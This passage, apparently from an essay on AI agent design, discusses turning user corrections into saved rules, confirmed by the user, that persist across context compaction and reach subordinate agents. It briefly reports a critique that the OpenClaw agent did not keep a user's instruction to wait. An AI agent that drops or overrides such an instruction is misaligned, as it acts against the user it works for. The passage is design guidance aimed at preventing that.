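The agent should show the user the candidate rules and their effects, and save one only after she chooses it. It also helps if she gives a reason. "We haven't finished her kitchen" points to the second rule, while "Not her" points to the first. Some corrections shouldn't become rules, because the user has only changed her mind about today's job.

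The rule then has to survive the next compaction. Huang criticizes OpenClaw for not treating Yue's instruction to wait as durable. The harness should store a lasting correction outside the context, load it for every job and pass it to any subordinate agents. If ordinary software can check the rule, the harness should also make it a permission.
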